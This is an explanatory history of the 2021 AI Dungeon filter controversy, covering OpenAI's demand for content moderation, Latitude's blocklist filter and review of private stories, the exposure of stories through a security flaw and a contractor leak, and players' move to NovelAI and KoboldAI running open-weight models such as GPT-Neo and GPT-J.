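# The 2021 AI Dungeon filter controversy and the move to open models

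## AI Dungeon, GPT-3 and OpenAI's demand for a filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives, writes the story with the player. In late April 2021 Latitude, the Utah start-up that runs the game, switched on a filter to block or flag sexual content involving minors. It said that people would read the flagged stories, including private ones that players had never published. Latitude acted because OpenAI, the San Francisco company whose GPT-3 model generated the game's text, required it to. In the same weeks a security flaw and a contractor's leak exposed private stories, and many players left for NovelAI and KoboldAI, which ran GPT-Neo and GPT-J, models that anyone could download.

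Latitude's commercial arrangement with OpenAI was less than a year old when the dispute began. Latitude's game, AI Dungeon, relied on GPT-3, which ran on OpenAI's servers under OpenAI's terms. Sixteen months earlier, the game had used a model that players could download to their own computers.

### How the game works

Text adventures date to the mid-1970s, when players of Colossal Cave Adventure steered the story with typed commands such as "Go west" (Publishers Weekly, *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, 2020). An author wrote the replies in those games in advance, whereas in AI Dungeon a person writes only the opening lines and the model generates the rest during play.

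A session reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of the game, shows what play was like. A wizard called Ragnar reaches a ruin in search of a spellbook, and the model writes that fire has destroyed it. The player types "search for another book", and the wizard finds a small, old one the next day. When the model writes that Ragnar feels weak and tired, the player discards this and asks for another continuation, in which he feels stronger than ever. The player then has Ragnar try to fly, which fails the first time and works the second.

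Nick Walton, who built the game as a student at Brigham Young University, explained how it works to Harris (2020) in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*. A language model predicts the most likely next word from the words before it. The computer adds that word to the text and repeats the process until it has a paragraph. The game's own code rewrites the player's command in the second person ("You search for another book"), joins it to the recent part of the story, sends the combined text to the model and trims any unfinished sentence from the reply.

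The model kept no separate record of characters, places or possessions. It worked only from the text in each request, which by August 2020 meant roughly the last 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to a thread by Walton (2020). Players could pin facts for the game to include in every request, and could edit, undo or regenerate any passage. A finished adventure mixed sentences the player had typed, sentences the model had produced, and model sentences the player had altered. Readers could not tell from the text alone who had introduced a theme, which became a serious problem once Latitude began banning people over what their stories contained.

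### From a downloaded model to OpenAI's servers

A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into a prediction. In November 2019, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* made the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, free to download. People now call this kind of model open-weight. Anyone with the weights could run it on their own or rented hardware without asking OpenAI.

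Walton had made a rough version of the game at a hackathon that spring, using a much smaller GPT-2 and a menu of generated options. For the December 2019 release, Walton replaced the menu with a free text field and fine-tuned the large model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of texts to change its style or subject matter. mxdwn's *AI Dungeon 2 is an “Infinite” Text-Based Adventure Game* reported, citing Walton's blog post, that Walton's training texts were interactive stories from chooseyourstory.com.

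The game first ran on Google Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's computers, and every new session downloaded the five-gigabyte model again. A hundred thousand people played within a week. Walton told Harris that bandwidth charges exceeded $20,000 within a few days; 50 Years of Text Games puts the final bill at $50,000 for three days. Walton took the game offline, and fans helped set up a peer-to-peer download so that players could share the model with each other. Once those files were circulating, neither Walton nor OpenAI could take them back. Walton then founded Latitude with his brother Alan to run the game as a business on the web and on phones.

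OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently, keeping the model's 175 billion parameters (another word for weights) private. Customers used the model through an API, sending text to OpenAI's servers and receiving a continuation. On the API's launch page, OpenAI gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by withdrawing access, whereas it could not recall a published model.

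Latitude was an early customer. The game moved to GPT-3 in July 2020 by most accounts, though 50 Years of Text Games says June. Paying subscribers got the stronger version, Dragon, while the free game ran on a smaller GPT-3 model, Griffin. In the announcement, AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade*, Walton described several weeks of work with OpenAI, including fine-tuning on AI Dungeon data. Customers could supply examples for such training through the API, but OpenAI kept the resulting model.

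That summer, the two companies were worried about unapproved access to GPT-3. People were using a cheap game subscription to try out the model, which OpenAI otherwise offered only to approved applicants. Walton disclosed that when a player wrote a custom opening, the older GPT-2 generated the first continuation, to prevent "backdoor access to the OpenAI API". Latitude also disabled certain tokens, partly to make the output safer.

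### Who controlled what by April 2021

OpenAI held GPT-3's weights and set the terms for using the model. It could monitor the text that passed through its servers and end a customer's access. Latitude ran the game, chose the stories used for fine-tuning, and decided which players to ban and which of its own filters to apply. Players controlled their prompts and edits and decided whether to publish the result.

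In *Taskup Data Incident*, a later AI Dungeon page on the contractor's leak, Latitude wrote that OpenAI had to approve all of its communications at the time. Latitude also wrote that OpenAI, as part of its search for the prohibited content, had sent some AI Dungeon text to an outside firm for labelling without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

OpenAI's published rules suggest that it trusted open-ended applications like AI Dungeon least. The rules on its launch page, as updated in September 2020, required every application to pass a review before going live. OpenAI considered open-ended products, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, "especially susceptible to misuse". It listed measures that would make them safer, such as content filters, active monitoring and limits on topic.

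Yet OpenAI exempted Latitude from using its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, which most customers had to use, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Wired gave no reason for the exemption, but a likely one is that the filters would have severely limited the game. OpenAI's filter sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe and was designed to err on the side of caution, according to an answer in *How does the content filter work?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. It would probably have flagged sword fights and love affairs. OpenAI also had some interest in the game's success, since its marketing material used AI Dungeon as an example of what the technology could do.

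Latitude had its own filter, called safe mode, which suppressed model output containing certain words. It was on by default, Utah Business found in 2021, but any player could switch it off. Because it filtered only words, sexual content could still get through. Some players told Wired that safe mode improved the erotic writing, because the model used euphemism and analogy instead. For a while in 2020, Latitude also automatically replaced one word for sexual violence with "respect".

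Walton told Utah Business in February 2021 that Latitude was working on the amount of pornographic output but preferred to help players avoid what they did not want to see rather than clamp down. Walton explained that developers of a game built on a language model have to add constraints because everything is possible from the start, whereas developers of a conventional game add each possibility themselves.

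### Why prohibited themes appeared unprompted

Some players deliberately steered their stories towards the prohibited content. But the model could also generate it without being steered, because of the two sets of text it was trained on.

OpenAI trained the underlying models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, on huge quantities of online writing, including a good deal of sexual material, and a model that learns to predict such text will sometimes produce it. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI conceded that it had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic training text less aggressively than it might have. The problem was not limited to GPT-3. Wired cited a study in which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI prompted five language models with text from the web and got toxic output from all five.

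The second layer was Latitude's own fine-tuning data. Players found unsafe material in the stories it used, and Latitude later admitted in a help page, *OpenAI and Filters*, that it should have screened them better. Independent evidence suggests that these stories influenced the game. *50 Years of Text Games* recounts that some writers at chooseyourstory.com noticed their characters' names turning up suspiciously often in AI Dungeon adventures. Latitude says that it removed the unsafe material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's base model contained such material too. Latitude never had a copy of the base model or its training text, so it could only have judged this from the outside, though OpenAI's admission about its filtering makes the claim believable. How much each layer contributed is unknown, but Latitude concedes that, as a result of the unsafe material, it banned some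 players for content they had not written.

According to Wired, players were already complaining in the game's early months, when it still ran on GPT-2, that it would sometimes write children into sexual scenes. Within days of the December 2019 launch, Walton acknowledged on Reddit that several players had sent in examples that made them deeply uncomfortable, and said that filtering technology was on the way. GPT-3, which arrived more than half a year later, wrote better prose, and one veteran player thought it was also more inventive with sexual themes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, describes the episode as one in which players manipulated a "GPT-3-powered game", but players had reported that the game itself introduced such content, and that it did so before it used GPT-3. It is unclear how often this happened, because Wired relied on players' posts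 and recollections, and Latitude declined to say how many adventures contained sexual content of any kind.

### Two accounts of the demand

OpenAI told Wired in May 2021 that in April a new monitoring system had detected some players typing words that led the game to generate the prohibited stories. OpenAI said it had asked Latitude to take immediate action. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that some moderation decisions are difficult but that this one was not.

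Latitude gave its version later, in an apology to players on AI Dungeon's help page, when OpenAI was no longer its main provider. It says that early in 2021 it noticed players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI about them. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit the material, a change Latitude says it agreed with. Latitude objected to then having to choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex and fantasy violence. It rushed to build its own.

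The accounts differ on who found the problem, but they can be partly reconciled. Latitude writes about published stories, which other players could read, while OpenAI's monitoring picked up what players typed. Latitude may well have raised the published stories first, and OpenAI may then have discovered the extent of the problem in its own traffic. Utah Business reports that OpenAI raised its concerns before Latitude's test of 26 April, which fits either version. Only the companies' correspondence could settle the order, and neither account quotes any.

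Latitude and Utah Business also differ on whether OpenAI changed the rules: Latitude describes a new prohibition, while Utah Business wrote that the content already violated OpenAI's terms of service. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021. It has an entry for 12 March 2021, on "detailed case-by-case requirements", and then nothing until August, when OpenAI added rules about code generation. A section of content guidelines appears only on 15 November. This is weak evidence against Latitude's account, because the 2021 entries concern a document about permitted uses of the API. A 2023 entry mentions merging OpenAI's "use case and content policies", so a separate content policy once existed and could have changed without appearing in this changelog. OpenAI could also have written new terms for Latitude alone.

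By September 2020, OpenAI had publicly reserved the right to cut off uses that caused physical, emotional or psychological harm, and applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their users. This power was broad, and OpenAI's few examples were harassment, deception, radicalisation, astroturfing (faked grassroots support) and spam, not sexual content. OpenAI could therefore have acted against AI Dungeon without a new rule, but Latitude could still have experienced an explicit ban as a change. In its 2022 review, OpenAI admitted that it had been slower to respond to some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy, but it did not name the cases.

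OpenAI published the detailed list seven months after the dispute, when it ended the API's waitlist in November 2021. OpenAI (2021) prohibited all content meant to arouse sexual excitement, saying that its systems could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. This ban went well beyond its demand in April, after which Latitude had publicly promised to keep supporting consensual adult content.

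Latitude had never treated the material as allowed. It told Wired that its staff had banned players for it before OpenAI's warning, and in the April blog post quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, it described the new filter as a way to enforce "our policies". If OpenAI already had the right to approve Latitude's communications that month, the post's wording is poor evidence of what Latitude thought about the demand.

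The accounts also differ on the filter itself. Latitude remembers a choice between two filters, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired in May that Latitude "now must use OpenAI's filtering technology". Perhaps OpenAI withdrew the option after Latitude's own attempt went wrong in public, or perhaps the choice was never as free as Latitude recalls. The balance of power is clearer. OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models, and if it had ended access, the game could not have generated its stories. According to AI Dungeon's help page, the "risk of getting shut down was real".

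## The filter, human review and the exposure of private stories

Latitude switched the filter on without telling players. On Monday 26 April 2021, some stories stopped in the middle, and the game showed the error message "The AI doesn't know what to say". Players suspected censorship and quickly worked out which subjects triggered the filter, Utah Business reported. Latitude explained the change only the next day, calling it a test in a blog post quoted by the AI news site ActuIA.

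Latitude's post defined the filter's target as sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy characters who appear to be minors. Players found that the filter also blocked stories about sex with animals, which the definition did not cover.

### From a typed line to a ban

The first check was an automatic filter. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes it as a blocklist of forbidden terms, which Latitude applied to both what players typed and what the model wrote. When the filter found a match, the player got the error message instead of a continuation, and the system could flag the story for review.

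A Latitude employee could then read the flagged story, even if the player had never published it. Latitude explained on Discord, a chat service that many players used, that the employee would stop reading if the flag looked wrong. If it looked right, staff "may look at the user's other stories" for further breaches, Vice reported. Walton told Vice that a developer read stories only in the "very few cases" in which a story broke the terms of service. That cannot be quite right, because someone had to read a flagged story to find out whether it broke the terms, so staff would also have read at least part of some stories that broke no rule.

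A ban was supposed to be the last step, after a person had reviewed the story. But Latitude acknowledges on AI Dungeon's help page that the first version of the filter banned some players automatically, and that some of those bans were mistakes. It gives no figures for the automatic bans or the mistaken ones.

### Why a laptop set off the filter

The best-known false positive was a sentence that, in TechSpot's version, read "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". Typing it could trigger the filter. Latitude did not explain the error in detail, but the filter probably looked for the words "8-year-old", which usually describe a child, without checking the noun that followed.

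Requiring a second, sexual or vulgar term nearby would not have solved the problem, because the two terms can be unrelated. This may have happened to Kagamirin02, a player who showed Vice a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle. The filter flagged it just after a swear word. In another of Kagamirin02's stories, the game would not let the main character, a mother, hug her children goodbye before work.

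The filter also missed some prohibited content, and some players posted screenshots of passages it should have caught. A longer list of words catches more prohibited content but also flags more harmless text, such as mentions of laptops. To reduce both kinds of error, Latitude needed software that took account of context.

OpenAI's own filter also had a high rate of false positives, according to documentation cited in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). The survey describes a case in which the filter marked an entirely positive statement as unsafe because it contained the word "lesbian".

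It is hard to say how often Latitude's filter made mistakes. Screen Rant, an entertainment site, wrote in June 2021 that false flags "seem to be the exception", but Latitude later said that even players who understood the policy had trouble creating stories because of false positives. Both accounts may be accurate, since Latitude adjusted the filter after its launch. Players' screenshots don't show the error rate, because people post the errors and have no reason to post the thousands of lines that went through normally.

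The errors were more serious because players could lose their accounts over text that the model had written. The game sent the recent part of the story back with every new action, so a sentence the model generated on one turn became part of the next turn's input, where the filter could flag it as the player's. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's article claimed that players were automatically banned for submitting the model's own text back to it. One comment is weak evidence of how the system worked, but it is consistent with Latitude's admission that it banned some players for text they had not written.

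*The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) criticises Latitude, arguing that it held players solely responsible for text that its own system had helped to write. The paper adds that the sudden change in moderation made an already opaque game harder for players to understand.

### The argument over human review

In April, Latitude said it read flagged stories to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. The first reason has some force, because when a filter produces many false positives, someone has to find them. Latitude also asked players to report errors, but players are unlikely to report passages that the filter wrongly lets through. Walton told Vice that every technology company was struggling with the tension between users' freedom and the community's safety.

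Latitude later gave another reason for reviewing stories by hand, saying it had to do so to remain compliant with OpenAI. If so, the April post left out what was probably the decisive reason. Players spent weeks arguing with Latitude about a practice the company may not have been free to drop.

Many players accepted the ban itself. Mimi, a player who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed because Latitude would read private fiction. Mimi and others said they understood why the company wanted to police public stories. Another player, Wolfe#7442, wrote on Discord on the day of the test that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that Latitude could later extend its enforcement arbitrarily. Latitude had promised to keep allowing other adult content, but OpenAI widened its own rules that November.

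CabbieCat, a player who had survived child sexual abuse, used the game to deal with that experience and valued being able to pause or edit a scene at will. Vice noted that a moderator might read what was essentially a diary for players like this. CabbieCat did not feel that Latitude had made the change to protect victims, and compared the change to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom. A reviewer working from the text alone would have struggled to tell why someone had written such a story.

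Some players also questioned the filter's purpose. In a tweet reproduced by TechSpot, one asked how it would protect any real person. Latitude's public position was that it had "zero tolerance" for the material, which did not answer that question.

A more accurate filter would have exposed fewer innocent stories to review, but it would have done little for Mimi or CabbieCat, who objected to strangers reading private writing at all. Meanwhile, the game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. The moderators of an unofficial Discord server effectively closed it for a time so they could sleep.

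### The August settlement

Latitude ended human review in August 2021, less than four months after it began. The company later wrote that it agreed with the players who had called the practice an invasion of privacy.

In the middle of that month, Latitude also announced a new arrangement with OpenAI, and Techdirt quotes the announcement. Until then, an input that triggered OpenAI's filter had stopped the game. Under the new arrangement, the game sent such inputs to Latitude's own models, which took longer to reply but let the player continue.

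The announcement implies that Latitude was by then using OpenAI's filter. OpenAI's spokesperson had told Wired in May that Latitude had to use it. The filter now determined which model would respond. OpenAI could keep text it objected to away from GPT-3, and Latitude no longer had to impose OpenAI's broader restrictions on all players, though its own ban on sexual content involving minors remained.

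This compromise was possible because Latitude could send blocked inputs to a slower model under its own control. In April, it had relied on OpenAI for all its language models and had no alternative. Latitude kept its new position on privacy and now promises in AI Dungeon's guidebook that it never moderates unpublished content.

### The security flaw

On 28 April, two days after the test began, an engineer using the name AetherDevSecOps published *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021). Players were already angry that Latitude's staff might read their private stories. They learned that outsiders could have read them too until a few days earlier.

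The flaw was in the function that let players vote for a story. A player's device sent the story's identifier to Latitude's server, which returned information about the story without checking whether the player was allowed to see it. The server could return the whole private record, including the text and the author's username. Latitude had numbered the stories in sequence, so an intruder could find the next one by counting upwards. AetherDevSecOps considered the numbering by far the biggest mistake. Long random identifiers would have made the faulty voting function much harder to exploit.

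Latitude also set no reasonable limit on the number of requests, so AetherDevSecOps could read about 1,000 records a minute. The engineer found the flaw on 18 April, collected data for a few hours and told Latitude on the 19th. Latitude repaired it before the report came out, and disabled voting, saving and commenting, which had the same weakness.

AetherDevSecOps had reported the same flaw before, and it had come back after Latitude fixed it. The engineer concluded that a private report was not enough and published this one as "leverage", so that pressure from players would make Latitude take security more seriously. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, a page on the game's help site, Latitude instead says that the engineer went public because the company took too long to disclose the incident. Only nine days passed between the warning and the publication, and the engineer's explanation fits the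 history better.

The two also disagree on the dates. Latitude says the engineer had access from 15 to 19 April. AetherDevSecOps says players created the downloaded stories on those days, and that the download took only a few hours. Latitude may have mistaken the dates of the stories for the dates of access.

Latitude did not formally notify players until nearly six months after the incident. Gizmodo Australia reported that, according to the notice, the engineer had obtained unpublished stories and the usernames attached to them, but no passwords or email addresses. Latitude said it had needed the time to review the data with outside specialists and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had used the flaw. But AetherDevSecOps found that Latitude had no alarm for unusual traffic, so an earlier intruder could have gone unnoticed. Players also had to trust the engineer's statement that the downloaded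 stories no longer existed.

### What the adventure statistics measure

Before deleting the stories, AetherDevSecOps counted how many contained adult language, and the result became the most widely repeated number of the controversy.

The download contained every adventure created over four days, about 343,000. AetherDevSecOps removed copied adventures, kept at most five from each player, and ignored multiplayer actions, opening prompts and everything the model had written. That left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million inputs typed by players. The engineer then searched these inputs, classing an adventure as explicit if it contained a word with only a sexual use, and as adult but not explicit if it contained a word that could be either sexual or innocent. By this method, 46.3% of the adventures contained adult terms, including the 31.4% that were explicit.

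AetherDevSecOps called both percentages lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete. This is reasonable for the explicit adventures, but the larger figure could also be too high. Some words have two meanings, and the search ignored context, the same problem that led Latitude's filter to flag a mention of a laptop. Adventures averaged about 21 player inputs, and a single matching word was enough to mark the whole adventure. The search therefore could not distinguish a story that was erotic throughout from one with a crude joke in it.

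The download also covered only four days of the game's history, in April 2021. AetherDevSecOps estimated from the numbering that players had created around 50 million adventures, so the download included less than 1% of them.

The most consequential error came afterwards. AetherDevSecOps had measured a share of adventures but wrote of "almost half of the userbase", and Vice quoted the phrase without correcting it. The share of players who wrote adult adventures could be lower than the share of adventures that were adult. For example, if one player has five adult adventures and five other players have one ordinary adventure each, half of the adventures are adult, but only one player in six has written any. The share of players could also be higher, if many people wrote one adult story among several others. The published figures do not show which was the case.

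The figures also do not include an estimate of the prohibited content. AetherDevSecOps counted adult language in general, most of which Latitude allowed, so the figures cannot show whether OpenAI was responding to a handful of players or to thousands. But they do show that a large share of the exposed stories was sensitive. AetherDevSecOps pointed out that a thief could have used this data for blackmail, much like data from an adult website.

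If the filter had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those 3.9 million inputs, it would have produced 3,900 false positives in four days, or nearly a thousand a day. Latitude's 20 employees could not have read every flagged story with care unless the real error rate was much lower. This may be why Latitude let the software ban people automatically.

In the analysis, AetherDevSecOps could separate players' inputs from the model's replies because the game stored them as different kinds of action. Latitude could presumably have made the same check before banning anyone, although passages that a player had edited would have been harder to judge.

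### The contractor's leak

A month later, on 27 May 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts of private text from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The excerpts came from data that OpenAI had passed on. Latitude has complained that people often treat this leak and the April flaw as one incident. In the earlier case, AetherDevSecOps had taken data from Latitude's servers, and it says that no individual story was ever released.

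Latitude traced the excerpts to a company called Taskup, which it had never used, and asked OpenAI about it. According to AI Dungeon, OpenAI investigated and replied that its data-labeling firm was using Taskup and that a single Taskup contractor had posted the excerpts. The contractor was labeling text to help OpenAI identify sexual content involving children. That text included game data that, according to Latitude, OpenAI had shared without Latitude's knowledge or permission. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the labeling firm.

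OpenAI wanted labelled text because a filter that considers context has to learn from examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI later built such a system. People sorted texts into categories following written instructions, and the software learned from their decisions. The researchers also needed a special procedure to find examples of rare content. The paper appeared more than a year after the leak and does not establish what Taskup's contractors received, but it explains why real stories would have been useful. It also suggests an uncomfortable trade-off for players, since replacing the crude filter with a trained one, the obvious remedy, required people to read more stories.

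The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one player, but nobody published it. Latitude, which collected no personal details apart from email addresses, believes the player may have typed real names and places into an adventure. Removing usernames from the samples would not have prevented this.

Latitude was again late to tell its players about the leak, and has called the delay a mistake. Its lawyers had advised it to finish reporting to data protection authorities first, a wait it now considers unnecessary. The leak came from OpenAI's own supply chain, and Latitude still needed OpenAI's approval for its communications. OpenAI took longer to permit disclosure than Latitude would have liked.

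Nearly all of this comes from Latitude, including the findings of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account. Its 2022 review of misuse discussed the labelling of toxic text and the mental health of the people who do it, but did not mention Latitude or the leak. Latitude had by then changed its main supplier and had reason to stress OpenAI's part in the affair, so its claims about permission and approval remain one side's account.

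## The move to NovelAI and KoboldAI

On 21 March 2021, five weeks before AI Dungeon introduced its filter, the volunteer research group EleutherAI published two language models that anyone could download. It added a larger one in June. Players and hobbyist programmers used these models to build replacements for AI Dungeon, which gave players who objected to the filter an alternative. The best known replacements were NovelAI, a paid website, and KoboldAI, a free program.

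### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a handful of enthusiasts on a Discord server who wanted to reproduce GPT-3. OpenAI had published neither the model nor its training text, so they assembled their own text, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Their first large models, GPT-Neo, had 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. In a history of the group's first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that members saw these models as practice for something much bigger and left them on hard drives for months before releasing them. People soon downloaded them more than 100,000 times, though nobody had expected much interest in such small models.

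GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in early June. Wikipedia's *GPT-J* gives the release date as 9 June, but the link to the announcement contains the date 4 June. Aran Komatsuzaki, who proposed the project, wrote that training took about five weeks on Google's processors.

It was unclear what Google thought of the project. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 253*, wondered whether Google wanted such models to spread, since it supplied some of the computing power without really acknowledging it. One explanation is that the processors came from a research programme that, as VentureBeat's *GPT-3's free alternative GPT-Neo is something to be excited about* describes, expects its users to share their work openly. Google may never have made a decision about these particular models.

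EleutherAI released GPT-Neo under the MIT licence, according to the *gpt-neo-2.7B* download page, and GPT-J under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let anyone use, alter and sell the software without having to publish their modified versions, so NovelAI could build a commercial product on free weights and keep its fine-tuned models private.

The new models could still produce sexual content unprompted. The developers' notes on the *GPT-J 6B* page of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, warn that the Pile contains lewd and abrasive text and that GPT-J may produce offensive passages without warning. The notes advise against offering the model to the public without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation. Anyone who ran GPT-J had to decide how to handle such text, as OpenAI and Latitude had with GPT-3.

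### What a home graphics card could run

To generate text quickly, a computer needs to hold the model's weights in its graphics card's memory. Programs can store each weight in two bytes, so GPT-Neo's 2.7 billion weights need about 5.4 GB, GPT-J's 6 billion about 12 GB, and GPT-3's 175 billion about 350 GB.

One of EleutherAI's published GPT-Neo files takes up 10.6 GB because it stores each weight in four bytes. Converting the weights to two bytes each halves the size. The graphics card also needs memory for the calculations and the story's text. KoboldAI's developers later recommended 8 GB of graphics memory for a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 16 GB for one with 6 billion.

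In 2021, many gaming cards had 8 GB of memory, but few had 16. A player with a good gaming computer could therefore run GPT-Neo, but usually had to rent or borrow a machine to run GPT-J. Players could also run a model on the computer's main processor, but each reply took much longer. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, which alone would have filled 22 cards of 16 GB.

Smaller models produced weaker writing. Hugging Face lists scores on several standard tests, two of which are relevant to storytelling. In LAMBADA, a model supplies the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation from four options.

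| Model | Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 5.4 GB | 62% | 56% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 12 GB | 70% | 66% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350 GB | 76% | 79% |

The GPT-3 scores are OpenAI's own, but EleutherAI's results were within about a point of them when it tested the largest GPT-3 model through the API. On HellaSwag, GPT-Neo was much closer to GPT-2, which ran the original 2019 game, than to GPT-3. GPT-J did about as well as Curie, one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models. Subscribers who had used Dragon, the stronger version of AI Dungeon, therefore gave up more by switching than free players, who were used to a smaller GPT-3 model.

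These scores are only a rough guide to how well a model writes fiction. Neither test measures whether a character stays consistent over an evening of play, and some test questions may have appeared in the training text. Komatsuzaki's announcement included a sample in which GPT-J stated that geese can fly at 1,000 miles per hour, an error that would matter less in a fantasy story than in an encyclopedia. GPT-J could also process 2,048 tokens at a time, about twice as many as AI Dungeon sent to GPT-3 in August 2020, so it could draw on more of the earlier story.

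### NovelAI: a hosted service on open weights

CoreWeave, which rented computers to NovelAI's founders, says they had a working prototype within two days of joining forces. It dates the official launch to late April 2021, but players could not yet use the service. About three weeks after Latitude's filter appeared, Utah Business reported that NovelAI had not yet reached alpha, the first round of testing. The open beta began on 16 June, according to NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

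NovelAI started with two models: Calliope, fine-tuned from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, and Sigurd, fine-tuned from GPT-J. NovelAI's *Models* dates Sigurd to 16 June, days after GPT-J came out, and Calliope to 16 July. The July date must be a mistake, since NovelAI also calls Calliope its first model and Sigurd its second. At first, only subscribers on the most expensive plan could use Sigurd, so many early customers were writing with a model much weaker than Dragon.

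A small team could work this fast because EleutherAI had already trained GPT-J on 402 billion tokens. NovelAI reports using 300 million for Sigurd, less than a thousandth as many, and CoreWeave describes the material as novels and short stories. Kurumuz, one of NovelAI's developers, also helped convert GPT-J to a format that a widely used software library could run.

NovelAI tried to address the privacy complaints by encrypting each story in the player's browser before storing it on NovelAI's servers. NovelAI does not hold the key, so a player who forgets the password loses the stories stored there. A flaw like the one in AI Dungeon in April 2021 would have given an intruder only encrypted text.

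However, the model cannot continue encrypted text, so the browser has to send part of the story unencrypted every time the player asks for a continuation. NovelAI says that it neither stores nor logs this text, but players cannot verify this. Encrypting saved stories would also not have prevented a leak like the one in May 2021, when a contractor leaked excerpts from text that OpenAI had passed on for labelling.

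NovelAI was still a hosted, proprietary service. It ran the models, set the terms and charged a subscription, and players could not download its models, Calliope and Sigurd. If it had changed its rules, its customers would have had as little say as AI Dungeon's players had.

NovelAI was in a much stronger business position than Latitude, though. It had its own copies of the weights, so if CoreWeave had stopped renting it machines, it could have moved them to another host. Latitude could not have done this in April 2021 because it did not have the weights for the models it used. EleutherAI also could not withdraw GPT-J, so if NovelAI had closed, someone else could have fine-tuned the same model for its customers.

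### KoboldAI: running the model yourself

KoboldAI was released publicly on 2 May 2021, six days after Latitude switched on its filter. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the creation of the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub to that evening, and the file history in KoboldAI (2021) shows an "Initial Upload" less than four minutes later. The developer warned users to expect bugs but had already built the main features, including undo, editing and saving, so the work may have started before the filter.

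KoboldAI is an interface, the part of the program a player sees and types into. It opens in a web browser and connects to a model the player chooses. In the local version, the player downloads a model such as GPT-Neo and runs it on their own computer to generate the story. No company needs to receive the text, so none can review it, leak it or ban the author.

Players without a suitable graphics card could use Google Colab, where AI Dungeon had first run in December 2019. By mid-May, KoboldAI offered a ready-made Colab file that ran GPT-Neo on Google's computers and connected it to the player's interface. KoboldAI also supported InferKit, a paid service with a small free allowance. Both options made players less independent than a local model did, because the story passed through another company's computers.

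The developer also made it easy for players to bring their old stories. A separate tool by the programmer CuriousNekomimi let them download their AI Dungeon adventures into a file that KoboldAI could open. NovelAI accepted old files too. CoreWeave wrote that the characters had become "almost like family" to many players, so having to abandon them would have been a strong reason to stay with AI Dungeon.

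KoboldAI's menu later grew to include many models fine-tuned by volunteers, sorted by purpose, with separate labels for adventures, novels and sexual content. One was AI Dungeon's original GPT-2 model from 2019, which players had shared with each other and which was converted to work with KoboldAI. Another was a version of GPT-Neo trained on the same stories as that model.

This freedom required either hardware or some technical skill. In *The KoboldAI Horde*, a post announcing a way for volunteers to share their graphics cards, dbzer0 wrote that people without powerful computers had typically had to pay for a service such as NovelAI or AI Dungeon. Colab was a free alternative, though dbzer0 noted that it took skill to use. The sharing system also brought back a privacy problem, because the owner of the computer that generated a story could read it.

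### How many players left

No available figure shows how many players left AI Dungeon. Its Google Play rating had fallen from 4.8 to 2.6 and was still dropping when Utah Business published its article in May, and some players were deliberately driving it down. The drop reflects players' anger but is a poor measure of how many left, because players could give the game one star and keep playing, or quit without rating it.

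NovelAI's Discord server grew from no members to more than 6,000 in the days after Latitude's announcement. Joining was free and the product did not yet exist, so membership showed only interest. Many members may have kept using AI Dungeon while they waited.

The strongest evidence of the move comes from CoreWeave, which reported that NovelAI grew to 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers in about three months. The subscriber count is more meaningful because subscribers were paying. At the current minimum price of $10 a month, 10,000 subscribers would bring in at least $100,000 a month. However, CoreWeave published the figures to advertise its services and did not say how many of these people had played AI Dungeon.

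The stories exposed in April give some idea of how large AI Dungeon was before the controversy. AetherDevSecOps, the engineer who downloaded four days' worth of adventures, kept at most five per player and still had 188,000, so at least 37,600 people started an adventure in those four days. Even if all of NovelAI's 10,000 subscribers had come from AI Dungeon, they would have been only about a quarter of that minimum, and a smaller share of everyone who played over a longer period.

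The total number of players who left AI Dungeon could have been well above 10,000. People who ran KoboldAI at home did not appear in any company's user count, and others went to smaller services such as HoloAI or stopped playing. A reliable estimate would need Latitude's figures for daily players and cancelled subscriptions before and after 26 April.

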